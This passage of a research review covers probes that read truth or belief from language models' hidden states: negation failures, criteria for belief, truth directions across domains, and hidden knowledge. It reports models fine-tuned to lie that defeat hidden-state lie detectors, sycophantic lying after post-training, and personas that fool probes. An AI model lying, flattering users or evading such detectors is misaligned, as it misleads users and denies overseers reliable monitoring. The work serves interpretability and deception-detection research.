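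About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. At layer 56, a classifier that tracked truth should have scored about 82% on negated science statements, and one that ignored the "not" about 18%. The actual score was 37%, which is closer to 18%. One explanation is that the classifiers mostly detected whether the things in a sentence belong together, as the earth, the sun and orbiting do.

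Burns and colleagues' contrast-consistent search did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann applied it to pairs of a statement and its negation, and its accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score for this method. At layer 56, a small neural-network probe gave the affirmative sentences an average score of 0.990 and the negated ones 0.012, although only about half of each group was true. The probe had learned to detect negation, which was enough to almost minimize the training loss. The journal version adds that linear probes could not detect negation in this way, but still found directions with low loss and no correlation with truth.

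Later methods handle negation much better. The classifier in *Truth is Universal* (2024), which was designed to handle negation, separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. The negation tests therefore exposed a defect in two early methods, and are only weak evidence that models lack a representation of truth.

### Properties that go with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual objection also applies to the later probes. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can label with confidence. Among such statements, the true ones also tend to be commonly believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe that tracked "true and commonly believed" would score almost the same as one that tracked "true".

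Adding well-known misconceptions to the data separates truth from popular belief, but it makes some high scores hard to interpret. If a probe gives a high score to the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains, it may be detecting popular belief, or it may be correctly detecting that the model itself believes the claim, and the label "false" doesn't show which.

Requiring the scores to be logically coherent doesn't isolate truth either, because other properties can meet the requirement, just as they can satisfy the loss in contrast-consistent search. For example, if a claim has a 0.6 chance of being both true and commonly believed, it has a 0.4 chance of being false or not commonly believed. These chances add up to one, as the chances of a claim and its negation do.

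A probe's score could even be the reverse of what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are the opposite of his opinions. His own purchases would reveal this, since he acts on his opinions, not the forecasts. This suggests that researchers should also check whether the model uses the quantity a probe has found.

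### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether an internal quantity counts as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A quantity can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

To test accuracy, researchers compare the probe's readings with the facts on questions where the model should have true beliefs. Someone learning an unknown language similarly starts by assuming that its speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest including claims the model couldn't know, such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way", for which a sensible credence is about 0.5. The 2023 classifiers did fairly well on affirmative science statements but failed on negated ones.

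Coherence concerns how a probe's scores fit together. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.8 to "Proust was a French author", it should give 0.1 to "Paris is not in France". The probability axioms also require it to give the two claims joined by "and" between 0.7 and 0.8. Rewording should make no difference, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same score as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can run this test without knowing which statements are true. The contrast-consistent probe at layer 56 met part of the criterion, because its scores for each statement and its negation added up to nearly one, but it failed on accuracy, so coherence alone is not enough.

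Uniformity means that one method of reading the hidden states should work across subjects. Researchers can test this by training a probe on some topics and applying it unchanged to others. Marks and Tegmark's probe transferred from number comparisons to translations. But Marks and Tegmark also found different truth directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein regard as weak evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a practical requirement. A model that represented truth differently for every subject might still track it, but nobody could read the model's beliefs about a new subject.

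The use criterion requires the model to rely on the quantity when it produces text. Researchers can test this by steering the quantity, which should change the output as if the model's belief had changed. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a user who wants to save money asks whether to buy a record player for $50 or a similar one for $75. If researchers push the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity, the model should recommend the $75 player as the cheaper one. Marks and Tegmark ran a narrower test, in which steering changed whether a model labelled statements TRUE or FALSE.

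Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria with linear probes. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was moderate, and the directions were consistent across domains when the training data were diverse. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts.

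Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that a state could meet these criteria without being a belief. It might be what philosophers call acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For example, a defence lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent and reason consistently from that claim while privately doubting it. Beliefs stay fairly stable across situations and respond to evidence, whereas acceptance also depends on what is at stake. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the situation and the stakes and see what changes. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse for this.

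Role-play is one way to vary the situation. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models adopt personas, such as a conspiracy theorist, whose views contradict the facts, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight probes they tested did not reliably flag the falsehoods, especially when the true and false answers came from the same persona. A signal that changes with the persona looks more like acceptance than belief. But the failures could also come from the probes' training data, and von Klinski and colleagues call for data in which truth doesn't coincide with other concepts.

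### Why answers and probes disagree

A model may seem to be lying if it gives a wrong answer while a probe on its hidden states favours the right one. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model asked "Is Sting a police officer?" The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, but a linear probe favours "no". Perhaps the model links the singer Sting with the name of his band, the Police.

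Liu and colleagues classified disagreements between a model's output and a probe by how much probability each gave to the right answer. They used "deception", without implying intent, for cases where the output gave it less than one third and the probe gave it more than two thirds. In "confabulation", the output also gave it less than one third, but the probe was unsure, giving it between one third and two thirds. In "heterogeneity", either the output or the probe was confidently right and the other was unsure.

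They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two early open models, on yes-or-no search questions (BoolQ), science questions (SciQ) and factual claims (CREAK). The accuracies for GPT-J were:

| Question set | Model's answer | Probe | Weighted average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probes were more accurate overall, but "deception" was rare on BoolQ and SciQ. On these two sets, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. CREAK had more "deception", but the probe also made many errors there.

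Much of the probes' advantage over the model's output came from better calibration on uncertain questions. Averaging the two could still help because each does better on different questions. If the probe gives the right answer 0.45 and the output gives it 0.90, their equal-weight average is 0.675, which corrects the probe's mistake. The output would not improve on the probe in this way if the probe had access to everything behind the model's answers.

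The comparison also favoured the probes, because they learned from labelled examples while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on questions and answers, its answers became more accurate than the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, though the probe remained 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. So a probe can be more accurate than a model's answers without revealing a belief the model concealed. Liu and colleagues tested only linear probes, with one prompt format per experiment, and they expect better prompts would change the pattern, especially on CREAK.

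To test a lie detector properly, researchers need models that represent one thing and say another. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) fine-tuned 13 reasoning models to lie and verified their hidden beliefs in their chains of thought. When a prompt led the underlying models to lie, detectors based on hidden states or token probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85. On the models trained to lie, their median fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, and 0.50 is what guessing would score. A language model that judged the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the verification had favoured beliefs that appear in that reasoning.

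Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot justify confident claims about what models believe. This supports the sceptics' claim that nobody has a reliable method for reading beliefs. It gives less support to the stronger claim that models have no beliefs, since these models' reasoning showed what they treated as true even when the probes missed it.

### A third class of statements

Most probes sort statements into true and false, so they have no place for a claim the model has never learned anything about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, a paper accepted at the language-technology conference EMNLP, identify three flawed assumptions behind such probes:

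- Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one axis, so whatever is not true must be false.
- Labels based on human knowledge match what the model has learned. A map shows that the city of Bissau is not in Congo, but a model may never have encountered Bissau.
- The signal is at the last token of the statement.

They therefore added a class called "neither", for statements where the model's knowledge supports neither the claim nor its negation. Since nobody can list everything a model has learned, they invented names for these statements, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The true and false statements covered city locations, word meanings and the uses of medicines, and each class included negated sentences.

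The sAwMIL method trains one probe for each of three classes, "true", "false" and "neither", using all the tokens in a statement. For the "true" probe, a first classifier scores every token. The method then keeps only high-scoring tokens from the part of the sentence that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and trains the final linear probe to separate these tokens from all others. A softmax turns the three probes' scores into class probabilities.

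Another step, conformal prediction, uses labelled examples to turn the scores into a set of possible labels. With a target of 90%, the set contains the right label for at least 90% of new statements like the examples. For an uncertain statement, the set might be "true or neither".

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained only on true and false statements often classified invented statements as true or false with high confidence. When asked directly, the models tended to overuse one label. The sAwMIL probe transferred best to the other datasets, and steering along its "true" direction affected correct words more than random ones.

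The comparison with the two-class probes is somewhat unfair, because those probes had no "neither" examples in training. A fairer comparison is with an ordinary three-class probe on the last token, which did about as well as sAwMIL on the dataset it was trained on but transferred less well to others.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models represent truth and falsehood separately, with a further signal for "neither". A single credence could also produce these three classes if statements above 0.8 counted as true, those below 0.2 as false, and the rest as neither. The "neither" probe may also be detecting unfamiliar names, such as "Staakess", regardless of what is said about them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that the use of invented statements to stand in for missing knowledge needs further validation.

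The other evidence is that the "true" and "false" directions are not exact opposites, but a mixture of truth and familiarity could also explain this. Suppose that true statements lie at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and invented ones at (0, −1), where the first coordinate is truth and the second is familiarity. If the classes are equal in size, the difference in means between true statements and all the others is (1.5, 1), and for false statements it is (−1.5, 1). The cosine between these directions is −0.38, not the −1 of exact opposites, even though truth lies along a single coordinate.

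The method also doesn't fully avoid the problem with human labels, because its "true" and "false" examples come from reference databases. Conformal prediction guarantees agreement with those labels, not with the model's own credences.

### A sentence about its own score

In *Truth is not a direction* (July 2026), Jansma argues that no probe can be right about every sentence. Jansma adapts a result by the logician Alfred Tarski, who showed that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for all its own sentences.

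A probe that classifies sentences as true or false will misclassify this one: "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." The sentence is false if the probe returns "true", and true if it returns "false". The argument works for any probe that the language can describe, including a nonlinear one, and English can describe the model, the layer, and the probe's weights and threshold.

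A real probe returns a definite number for the sentence, perhaps 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, that counts as "false", so the sentence is true and the probe is wrong. Strictly, this is a paradox only if one assumes that the probe is always right.

Jansma also considers whether scores between 0 and 1 would help. Let *x* be the truth value of "This sentence is not true". Then

*x* = 1 − *x*

which gives *x* = 0.5. But this doesn't work for "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". If its score is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false and should have a score of 0. If its score is below 0.5, the sentence is true and should have a score of 1. Excluding statements with sharp cut-offs like this would restore consistency, but then the language could no longer make exact claims about scores.

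To illustrate the argument, Jansma built a probe for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, from the difference in means of 120 labelled sentences. It classified 94% of 36 new sentences correctly, with an AUROC of 0.98, and its only mistakes were on arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five". Its scores on the attack sentences, which refer to the probe's own score, were scattered. The probe correctly scored "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone did not cause the scatter. Jansma calls this a toy example, and the argument doesn't depend on it, since no pattern of scores could have made the probe right about the attack sentences.

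The argument rules out a perfect universal truth probe. A probe that fails on a sentence about its own output could still correctly classify every ordinary statement about cities, medicines and history. Jansma expects truth probes to remain useful for understanding models and detecting misaligned behaviour.

The argument also doesn't show that models lack credences. It applies equally to a panel of human experts who must label the sentence "This panel will label this sentence false", and that doesn't mean the experts have no beliefs. A probe could measure a model's credences perfectly and still be wrong about some sentences, because the credences themselves can be wrong.

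## Is there one truth direction or many?

A single truth score is useful only if one direction works for every subject, wording and situation the model handles. Suppose a company fits a probe on statements about cities and uses it to flag false claims in a medical chatbot. If truth about medicines lies along another direction, the scores will be meaningless, and the company won't be able to tell by looking at them. Fitting a new probe for each subject would require labelled examples, which don't exist for questions nobody can answer yet.

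### Why a truth direction would form

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) explain how a truth direction could arise from ordinary text prediction. They start from the premise that false statements tend to appear together, so a model that has just read one should expect another. Their evidence comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certain to have happened or certain not to have. About 2.1% of the events had not happened. If these were scattered at random, 0.044% of pairs from the same article would consist of two events that hadn't happened, but the actual figure was 0.090%. This is loose support, because reporting that something didn't happen is not making a false claim.

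They then built artificial data in which the pattern is exact. Each sequence has a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France Paris Japan Tokyo". A hidden bit decides whether the sequence is truthful. If it is, both attributes are right, and if not, both are random draws. With 80% truthful sequences and 100 possible attributes, a model that has memorized the facts but ignores the bit should give the right second attribute a probability of

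0.8 + 0.2 × (1/100) = 0.802

If the model identifies the sequence as truthful, it can give the right attribute a probability of 1, but if it identifies the sequence as random, it should give every attribute a probability of 0.01.

The first pair almost always shows whether the sequence is truthful or random. If the first attribute is wrong, the sequence must be random, and if it is right, the sequence is truthful with probability 0.8/0.802 = 0.9975. Knowing which kind of sequence it is lowers the average loss on the second attribute from 2.03 to 1.33 bits, so training rewards a model for inferring it.

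Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a one-layer transformer can do this. At "France", the attention layer adds the predicted attribute, "Paris". At the next token, it subtracts the attribute that appears in the text. If the text has "Paris", the two cancel, and if it has "Rome", both remain, so the hidden state is shorter after a true pair. Layer normalization then rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. This enlarges what is left after a true pair, including the prediction for the second attribute, so the model becomes more confident. It also turns the difference in length into a difference that a linear probe can detect.

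In a version with 512 subjects and 99% truthful sequences, the model first memorized the facts, within 1,000 batches of training. At that stage it gave the memorized attribute a probability near 1 even after a false pair. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences, and at about the same time the model became less confident after false pairs. The direction never formed when the model was trained on 512 subjects with only truthful sequences.

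Small transformers trained on ordinary sentences followed the same order. An existing model, Llama 3 8B, also behaved as the theory predicts. It assigned the right completion a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones, and steering along the difference in means tended to raise that probability again.

"Truth" in the artificial data just means the attribute that usually follows a subject, so the same process could produce a direction for popular belief. The experiments also don't show whether different topics share a direction, because each model trained on only one relation, such as where people work. The answer might depend on whether writers who are wrong about medicine also tend to be wrong about history. If they do, one shared signal helps to predict text on both topics. Otherwise, separate signals would predict the text just as well.

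### A direction that flips with negation

The early probes that failed on negated statements looked like evidence against a shared direction. In *Truth is Universal*, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained the failure with a model in two parts:

hidden state ≈ average + *τ* *t*_G + *τp* *t*_P

Here *τ* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Truth shifts the hidden state the same way along the general direction *t*_G whether the statement is affirmative or negated, but the shift along the polarity-sensitive direction *t*_P reverses when the statement is negated.

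Suppose *t*_G is (1, 0) and *t*_P is (0, 1.5):

| Statement | Position | Score along (1, 1.5) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 | 1 |
| Affirmative, false | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 | −1 |
| Negated, true | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 | 1 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 1.5) | 1.25 | −1 |

The difference in means for affirmative statements alone points along (1, 1.5). It separates those statements perfectly but misclassifies every negated one. Training on both kinds of statement cancels the second coordinate and leaves the general direction, which classifies all four cases correctly. *Truth is Universal* reports this two-part structure in Gemma 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe the resulting classifier, which reduces each hidden state to two numbers, its positions along the general truth direction and along a direction that detects negation,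 and computes a probability from them.

Real measurements can closely resemble the example. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) fitted a direction to affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B. That direction's AUROC was 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated statements.

Some reversals may come from the test data instead. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on only the words of Marks and Tegmark's statements, with no access to a language model. These classifiers were close to useless on most of the datasets. But one trained on the statements about cities scored 0.35 on their negations, which is below chance. The negated set repeats every pair of city and country with "not" inserted and the label switched, so a classifier that has memorized the pairs gets them wrong. Memorized pairs can't explain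 Vicidomini's 0.079, because that test used facts absent from training.

### Different layers and harder tasks

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the two-part model describes a temporary stage in the computation. They trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on such sentences. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, but those from the middle layers did well.

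They also measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each of Bürger's directions. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, which *Truth is Universal* had analysed, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, the general direction dominated. A study of a single layer could therefore find no general direction, two equally strong directions or one dominant direction, depending on the layer.

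In the later layers, the general direction also works poorly for some kinds of statements. Probes trained on facts about single cities transferred to statements about two cities joined by "and", but transferred poorly to statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained some of the information that the first probe missed.

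In arithmetic, a probe trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, averaged 0.96 on the factual statements at layer 25, but probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. These low scores are weaker evidence for separate truth directions, because a model that reads "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" once, without writing out any steps, may not have worked out whether it is true. The probe would then have no representation of its truth to find. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the model could answer such questions.

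The probes were also sensitive to the prompt. Those trained on bare statements often did worse when the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement. The drop in performance was consistent across layers on the counting tasks, but on simple facts it was large in some layers and small in others.

### A spectrum from general to specific

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that "one truth direction or many" is a false choice. They propose that some directions in a model work for almost all kinds of statement, some work for only one kind, and others fall in between.

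Their main tests used Llama 3.3 70B and five types of truth: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (water boils at 100°C at sea level), logical (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C), fictional (Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor) and ethical (whether an action is wrong). They added two kinds of lying:

- For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a made-up biography of an expert who favours a particular answer. The model lied in this sense if it dropped its original answer for the expert's. Each lie was paired with a case in which the same expert favoured the model's original answer.
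- For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt was "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". A true statement then goes against the instruction, so it counts as the lie.

Within each domain, probes had an AUROC above 0.95. A probe trained on any of the five types of truth also worked well on the other four. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying.

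The expectation-inverted result is hard to interpret because its labels are the reverse of literal truth. A probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0, and one that tracked obedience to the prompt would score near 1, so 0.55 suggests that the probes tracked neither consistently. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a related ambiguity. When a model is told to be truthful, the true answer is also the answer it is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on such cases can learn either property.

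The sycophancy result is stronger evidence against a single direction. Directions that separated true from false statements in five domains hardly separated sycophantic answers from the answers paired with them, even when Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly. For those questions, the sycophantic answer is false and its partner is true.

### What a joint probe can establish

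One probe trained on all the domains together did about as well as the best separate probes. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist and that training on a single domain fails to find them. This is correct if a truth direction is any direction that separates true statements from false ones, but it doesn't mean that the model has a single underlying quantity for truth.

Suppose that factual statements lie at (1, 0) when true and (−1, 0) when false, while answers to a pushy user lie at (0, 1) when honest and (0, −1) when sycophantic. A probe along the direction (1, 1) classifies all four correctly, but it does so by adding two unrelated quantities that the network stores separately. The probe would miss a third kind of lie stored along a third coordinate. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be sums of this kind, and they warn that even a broadly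 trained detector could miss new types of deception.

They also tried to isolate directions that work across all domains and directions that work in only one. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, and trained another on what was left. Each of the first five directions they found this way worked across all the domains. After removing the shared directions, they could still find directions that were accurate in one domain and close to chance in the others.

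Counting directions in this way can overstate how many quantities the model represents. In the earlier example with truth along (1, 0) and city size along (1, 1), logistic regression tends towards (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves each state's position along (1, 1), which still depends partly on truth, so a second probe would find another "truth direction". The directions specific to one domain might also reflect patterns in the false statements that the researchers generated for that domain with a language model, a risk that Ying and colleagues acknowledge.

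### When perpendicular directions agree

Ying and colleagues show that two truth directions can be related even when the cosine of the angle between them is near zero, which researchers often treat as a sign that they are unrelated. Hidden states in their model have 8,192 coordinates, but nearly all the variation in their data lies along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ greatly along the other directions and still agree on every real statement.

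They therefore weight each direction by how much the test data vary along it. If *w*_A and *w*_B are the two probes' directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, the adjusted similarity is

*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B / √[(*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_A)(*w*_Bᵀ Σ *w*_B)]

The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. If the hidden states have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second, the adjusted similarity is 99.91/100.09, or 0.998.

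Across pairs of datasets, the adjusted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other (R² = 0.98), while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. The high figure is partly expected, because the adjusted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose scores closely follow those of an accurate probe will also be accurate. The measure can't predict performance on a subject without labels, because it needs a probe trained on that subject. It is mainly useful as a reason for caution about earlier claims that truth directions are unrelated because they are perpendicular.

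### Sycophancy after post-training

Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, seems to make a model represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues trained probes on the types of truth other than ethical and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC fell from 0.74 before post-training to 0.62 after it in the 70B Llama model, and from 0.74 to 0.59 in the 8B model. The Qwen models showed the same pattern only when the researchers penalized large probe weights more heavily. They suggest that this change may help to explain why assistants are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether reversing it would reduce sycophancy.

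*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found more overlap between sycophancy and lying than earlier work had, by using the same prompt format for both. It compared the two directions in the attention heads that contribute most to them and found cosines from 0.43 to 0.81, where 1 would mean identical directions. The paper attributes the earlier finding of limited overlap to differences in prompt format. Some of the apparent separation between truth directions may therefore come from prompt format, but directions with a cosine of 0.43 still differ substantially.

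### Steering with general and specific directions

If a general direction is the quantity that a model relies on, moving the hidden states along it should make right answers more likely. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the change in

ln[P(right answer) / P(wrong answer)]

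Steering along directions specific to one domain raised the log odds of the right answer by 0.05 on average, increasing the odds by about 5%. Steering along the general direction lowered the log odds by 0.07, reducing the odds by about 7%. The effects were largest where the model already strongly favoured the right answer and small where it favoured the wrong one, so steering mostly adjusted existing confidence and did not correct mistakes.

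Ying and colleagues think the general direction did worse because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, while the test contained only factual questions. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm, which fits both this explanation and the idea that a joint probe adds up several quantities. A direction like (1, 1) can detect both factual errors and sycophancy, but adding it to a hidden state changes both quantities, even when only one needs to change.

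Marks and Tegmark got much larger effects when they steered a model's choice between the labels TRUE and FALSE. Their model had to judge a statement, whereas Ying and colleagues' model had to recall a fact. A direction might be important for judging statements but have little to do with recall.

### How many dimensions the signal has

Vicidomini measured how much a single direction can capture in 14 small models. The method starts from pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and subtracts one hidden state from the other at the final full stop. It then finds the direction along which these differences are largest. Labels serve only to choose which end of the direction means "true". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this direction and a full linear probe had the following AUROCs:

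| Statements | Single direction | Full probe |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts that the model knows | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| CounterFact, which includes many obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| CounterFact mixed with TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 |

The full probe's performance dropped only a little when the material became more varied, but the single direction's performance dropped a lot. This is consistent with the direction of truth varying by subject, which would make one direction fitted to a mixture of subjects a poor compromise.

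Vicidomini also argues that models that can produce more facts need fewer dimensions to represent truth. On CounterFact, the full probe's advantage ranged from 0.007 to 0.150 across the 14 models, and Vicidomini says that within each family it shrinks as the share of facts the model can produce rises. The published figures don't consistently support this. In both the Gemma and the Granite pairs, the advantage was larger for the model that could produce more of the facts.

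Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, studied how 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters represent whether an answer supplied to them is correct. They trained probes on different numbers of dimensions of the hidden states, choosing the dimensions that best matched the correctness labels. On TruthfulQA, the probes did best with two to eight dimensions for every model. The hidden states varied along about 8 to 12 dimensions at the best layer, so the correctness signal occupied only part of that space.

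One dimension already came within 0.02 to 0.07 of each model's best AUROC. Within the reduced space, simply checking whether a hidden state is closer to the average for right answers or the average for wrong ones matched the trained probe. That comparison depends only on the state's position along the line between the two averages, which is a single number. The additional dimensions helped to place the line accurately, so these numbers don't mean that a model has up to eight separate measures of correctness.

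Cho and colleagues tested how many dimensions affect a prediction of correctness. They swapped part of the hidden state between a right and a wrong answer and looked for the smallest part that would also switch the predicted correctness. In the five models they tested, the swap worked best with one to five dimensions.

When Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA alone, the probes transferred badly, with an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other question sets. Training on several sets and testing on a held-out one raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models, but hardly helped in the three GPT-2 models. The held-out test is better evidence for a shared signal than testing a joint probe on the domains it trained on, because the direction had to work on a set that was new to it. They left a fifth set, HaluEval, out of the average because its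 format is very different. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, although probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99.

### How context changes the direction

Most of these experiments present a statement by itself, but assistants often work with documents in the prompt. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) studied how a document affects the truth direction in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each claim, they told the model to support it in one run and refute it in another, then took the difference between the hidden states just before the true and the false response. They did this with and without a relevant passage and measured the angle between the two difference vectors.

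In early layers, the vectors were close to perpendicular. The angle between them shrank in the middle layers but never reached zero, and in later layers it stayed level or grew again. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it. A truth direction fitted without documents might therefore be least reliable when a document corrects the model.

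The angles probably overstate the change, because each vector comes from a single claim and contains a lot besides truth. If two vectors share a truth component of length 1, and each also has an unrelated component of length 1, the angle between them is 60°. Ordinary angles like these can also be large between directions that rank real statements the same way. A more direct test would be to apply a direction fitted without documents to statements with documents.

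### What would show one usable quantity

*The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends testing one frozen direction in every condition and reporting its score beside that of a probe retrained for each condition. The two scores together distinguish cases that either would confuse:

| Frozen direction | Retrained probe | Likely explanation | Example from Poulis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The same direction works here | One-step arithmetic probe used on facts about cities |
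| Near 0 | High | The direction mixes truth with a property that has reversed | Early-layer probe used on negated statements |
| Near 0.5 | High | The information lies along another direction | Probe for lists of two cities used on lists of five |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | A linear probe can find no signal | Three-step arithmetic in one prompt format |

If a frozen direction performed well across new subjects, wordings and situations, that would be evidence for a single usable quantity. For example, researchers could fit a direction and a threshold on facts, arithmetic and fiction, then apply both unchanged to sycophantic answers, role-play and documents that contradict the model. A classifier that sees only the words should perform close to chance (0.5) on the same tests. If the threshold had to be refitted each time, the direction could still rank statements within a subject, but a statement's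 score of 0.8 would mean different things in different settings.

A probe could pass all of these tests by adding up several quantities that happen to cover the test cases, so evidence for a single truth direction would also have to include steering. Moving the hidden states along the direction should make true answers more likely in all of these situations, including plain factual recall, where Ying and colleagues' general direction made them less likely.

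## Do hidden states know more than the output shows?

A company that wants to flag unreliable answers can compute a score from a model's output or train a probe on its hidden states. If the best output score separates right answers from wrong ones as well as the probe does, reading the hidden states adds little, and a dedicated confidence variable inside the network would add little too. If the probe does much better, the network has information about truth that never reaches the user.

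Hidden states contain at least as much information as the output the network computes from them. How much more depends on whether "output" means one sampled answer, its token probabilities, a stated confidence percentage, the agreement among many samples, or the model's verdict when asked to check an answer. A researcher who compares a probe with only the weakest of these will nearly always find extra information in the hidden states.

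### Right answers that a model ranks first but never produces

The best evidence for a surplus comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For one question,

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

K is like an AUROC within a single question. A probe can't raise K just by detecting that a name in the question is obscure, since the name is the same for every candidate answer. Scores based only on token probabilities are "external", and scores that use hidden states are "internal". A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external one.

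One of their questions for Gemma 2 9B was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The scores for six candidate answers were:

| Answer | Right? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
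| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, although it gives even the best answer a score of only 0.465. A threshold of 0.5 would have rejected every candidate, but K measures only ranking.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had a language model grade them, and added the right answer if it wasn't among the samples. Their probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state after the question and a candidate answer. Its training questions shared no subjects or answers with the test questions, so it couldn't have learned the facts from its labels.

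The probe had a higher average K than any external score for every model and type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. In a smaller test with 200 samples per question, the gap was 12.5% for Qwen3-32B.

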